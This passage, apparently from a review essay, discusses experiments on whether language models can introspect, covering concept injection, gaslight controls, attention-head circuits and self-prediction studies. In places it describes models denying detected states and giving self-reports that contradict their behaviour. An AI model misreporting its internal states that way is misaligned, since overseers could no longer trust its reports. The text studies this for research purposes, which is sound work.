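Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its activations when it classifies a film review as positive, but nobody says that it is introspecting on them. They also require second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations, such as that an answer was a guess. Accurate reports alone can't show that this is happening, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate without monitoring anything as its own state.

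Some experiments didn't even establish privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues derived labels from a model's activations as it read sentences about everyday actions, then had the model predict the labels of new sentences from examples. The model succeeded, but it may not have needed to read its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the numbers that represent the input tokens before the network's layers process them, and the classifiers did as well as the model or better. When the researchers kept the sentences but defined the labels arbitrarily, without regard to meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

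A study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the same problem. A model had learned, for example, that Paris is the capital of France, but the prompt contained evidence for Rome. Cases were sorted into three groups by how strongly the model's activations favoured the learned answer, and the model had to predict each case's group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that received only names such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, scored 50% and 57%.

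Concept injection doesn't have this weakness, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "my state is unusual" and "someone changed my activations" were true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections above chance, often called this an injected thought too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models from Lindsey's study because those aren't accessible outside Anthropic.

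This is a good reason not to conclude from Lindsey's original test that a model detects changes to its activations as such, but it is weaker evidence that models can't do so. When the only options are injection and no injection, calling the gaslight trials an injection isn't clearly wrong, since someone did put the concept there. With three options, a model could have classified these trials correctly by rereading the instruction to be obsessed, which was still in the context window. A model that failed to do so may have misunderstood the options, and Qwen3 32B showed a strong preference for "no intervention". It would help to know how people answer when someone tells them to keep thinking about bread and then asks where the thought came from.

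### Following the signal through the network

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its report. One group of features promotes the model's default answer, "No". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the "No" features. Many different injections lead to this same final step.

The base model lacks this circuit. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public versions from each stage of training, reliable detection appeared only after the model had trained on pairs of better and worse answers, not after it had trained just to imitate good ones. Macar and colleagues suspect that post-training also hides some of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts, which would explain why detection rose so much in Gemma when they suppressed refusals. A model's denial that it has detected anything is therefore weak evidence about what its network can detect.

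*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest later evidence that these reports reflect more than a general sensitivity to anything odd. The researchers showed three small models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one position or at none. The model had to answer with the position or with "none". The researchers used only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own text and no second model had to interpret the answer. They then replaced the concepts with random patterns of the same size. The table gives the results with the positions numbered from 0 to 9 in order.

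| Model | Finds the concept | Finds a random pattern | Says "none" when there is no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 0.8% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 6.7% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 93% |

If the models had reacted to any large disturbance, they should have found the random patterns too. In another control, the researchers injected nothing and replaced a word in the list with the concept's name. The models chose that word's position at most 11% of the time. These controls address the objection that the models merely detect that a trial is irregular.

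However, the comparison with random patterns favours the concepts. Zou and colleagues searched each model's English vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best, but they didn't select the random patterns in any way. They also chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. Their word replacements are a mild test, because one more unrelated word hardly stands out in a list of unrelated words. An instruction to be obsessed with something is much more unusual, and they didn't report a test of that kind.

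Zou and colleagues also found two groups of attention heads, which are the parts of an attention layer that determine what information to move. "Gate" heads affect whether the model reports a position at all, and "router" heads affect which one it reports. To separate their roles, they combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another. The models named the position the router activity came from in 38% to 40% of trials and the position the gate activity came from in 3% to 5%. With the gate heads set to their normal values, the models mostly answered "none" even when the router heads carried the injection's location.

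Zou and colleagues take this as evidence of a metacognitive representation, because the disturbance doesn't lead directly to an answer. But a burglar alarm also has one circuit that controls whether it sounds and another that shows which door is open, and we wouldn't say it represents its own state in the way a thought about a thought would. The study makes it much clearer how the report is produced, but it doesn't show the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require.

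*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can easily carry the information needed for such a task. The researchers injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. In OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time at an early stage of training, when the model's own answers were no better than guessing. In the finished base model, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The classifier scored 37.2% even in an untrained network with random weights, against about 11% for guessing. A model can therefore succeed at this task by using information that is already easy to read from its activations, without any wider ability to inspect its own computation.

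These results also cast doubt on the idea that models detect only meaningful concepts. Half of the injections used random patterns, so the base model must have located at least 79% of those to reach 89.6% overall. Rubin and colleagues' prompt required the model to choose a sentence, while Zou and colleagues' test allowed the answer "none", which the models usually gave for random patterns. The location may have been available in both cases, with the gate heads keeping it out of the answer in Zou and colleagues' test. The studies also differ in model size and in how much text each injection covered. Testing the same model with and without the option of "none" would show how much that option matters.

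### States that arise without an injection

Reliably detecting injections would matter little if the ability had nothing to do with ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the parts of a model that detect anomalies also contributed when the model reported signals that had arisen naturally. "Causal bypass" means that a report is accurate for the wrong reason, as when someone remembers running upstairs and correctly infers that her pulse is fast. Models relied less on such shortcuts after training in which researchers changed the state itself.

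*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) is less encouraging. The researchers injected a "pain" state, meaning a pattern of activations, whether or not the model felt anything. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a classifier could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training, it almost never reported the state more often than in matched control trials, even though some of the questions came while the state was present. The largest difference was 2.2 percentage points, in one condition.

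A person in pain may hide it, but she can normally report it easily when a doctor asks. The model's self-reports contradict its behavior, as when someone limps but says that her leg is fine.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 study of the internal patterns that a model can put into words suggests why a state might affect behaviour without appearing in reports. If a state lies outside that set, the model may be unable to report it, however strongly it affects the answer. Researchers could check whether the pain pattern is in the set before training and whether learning to name it moves it there. Failure to report a state outside the set is also weaker evidence against introspection, since people can't report most of what happens in their brains either. But the study doesn't by itself establish second-order computation, because a model could put the pattern for France into words without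 representing that it is thinking about France.

Researchers reported in March 2026 that asking a model to rate one of its internal states with a number disturbs that state. This is a problem for questionnaires that ask a model to rate its anxiety or confidence from 0 to 10. A study that compares the rating only with activations recorded during the answer could find a good match but reveal little about the state before the question. Recording activations just before the question as well would show how much the question changed them.

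### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test for privileged access without injecting anything, by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour using the same records of that behaviour. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

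But the network could have done this by simulation. Someone who is asked what she would order at a restaurant can imagine reading the menu and see what appeals to her, without knowing anything about how she chooses. A network can likewise compute what it would answer and report some feature of the result. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but not as second-order computation.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found in 2025 that similarity could produce the same advantage. They asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. A woman's identical twin may likewise predict her choices better than a stranger can, but through similarity rather than introspection. The outsider in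 Binder's study was a different model, so it may have done worse partly because it was less similar to the model it was predicting.

A model can also use common sense to guess its own preferences, since most people, and the characters in most texts, prefer a quiet hotel to a noisy one. To avoid this problem, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues in 2025 trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of fictional characters, each of whom gave random weights to features such as price and noise. The training showed the models which option to pick but never the weights. In a separate conversation, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, they reported the weights fairly accurately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about their preferences instead of observing a decision as it happened.

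Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same method to look at what changes inside a network when its reports become accurate. They trained the open model Qwen3 32B on the choices of 100 characters. One of them was Gregor Samsa, who was choosing a washing machine. Each character valued an option x by adding up its five features, with a weight p for each:

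U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

The researchers inferred from the model's choices which weights it was using, then compared these with the weights it reported. Early in training, the weights it used already correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices. Its reports were then about as accurate as those of people whom Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked how much features such as rent mattered to them.

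Atkinson and colleagues found that the preferences had moved to earlier layers as the reports improved. They suggest that this made the preferences available to parts of the network that could already put information into words. To test the idea, they trained the smaller Qwen3 14B with its later layers fixed, so that it had to store the preferences in the earlier layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

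They also measured whether the same parts of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and models with inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. Switching on the parts that mattered most for one task restored much more of the other task in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. So the reports seem to depend on what produced the choices, as grounding requires. But the two groups overlap too much for this measure to show whether a particular model's report is grounded.

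The method leaves it unclear whose preferences the model is reporting. The prompt says "Imagine you are Prometheus", and the model may have learned facts about Prometheus that it uses both to choose for him and to describe him. Asking what Prometheus would want, without telling the model to be him, would help to settle this. If the model answered just as accurately and used the same parts of the network, the experiment would show that it can describe a preference it has learned, but not that it has special access to its own.

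### Confidence without self-monitoring

Researchers who study people have faced the same difficulty. A person who is usually right when she feels sure may be monitoring her own thinking, or she may be relying on simple cues. In 1997, the psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people judge how well they will remember something partly from cues such as how familiar it seems, without inspecting the memory itself. Familiar things are often easier to remember, so these judgements are often right.

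Even a very simple decision process can produce useful confidence. Suppose Maria has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right, and the evidence in her brain is a number x, which is positive for right and negative for left. She answers according to its sign. If x is measured in log-odds, the probability that her answer is correct is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−|x|))

Maria's answer has a 62% chance of being right when x = 0.5 and a 95% chance when x = −3. She could report her confidence accurately from the size of x alone. This is a first-order process because it uses only the evidence about the dots and no representation of her own decision. A language model could do the same with the probabilities behind its answer, so a good match between its confidence and its accuracy isn't enough to show self-monitoring.

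To identify second-order monitoring, we need a case where its predictions differ from the formula's. The formula never gives less than 50%, so someone who relied only on the size of x could never think that her last answer was probably wrong. People often think this immediately after pressing the wrong key, and a separate process that checks the response against the evidence could explain why. To show such a process in a language model, researchers would have to rule out that the model had simply read its own answer and worked the question out again.

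Researchers who study animals have had a similar dispute. Monkeys can decline a memory test that they would probably fail, which looked like evidence that they know when they remember. Carruthers argued in 2008 that first-order processes could explain this behaviour. Singh and colleagues say that progress on this question required brain recordings as well as behavioural data. Researchers can already record and change every activation in an open model, so they can test these explanations in more detail than is possible in a person or a monkey.
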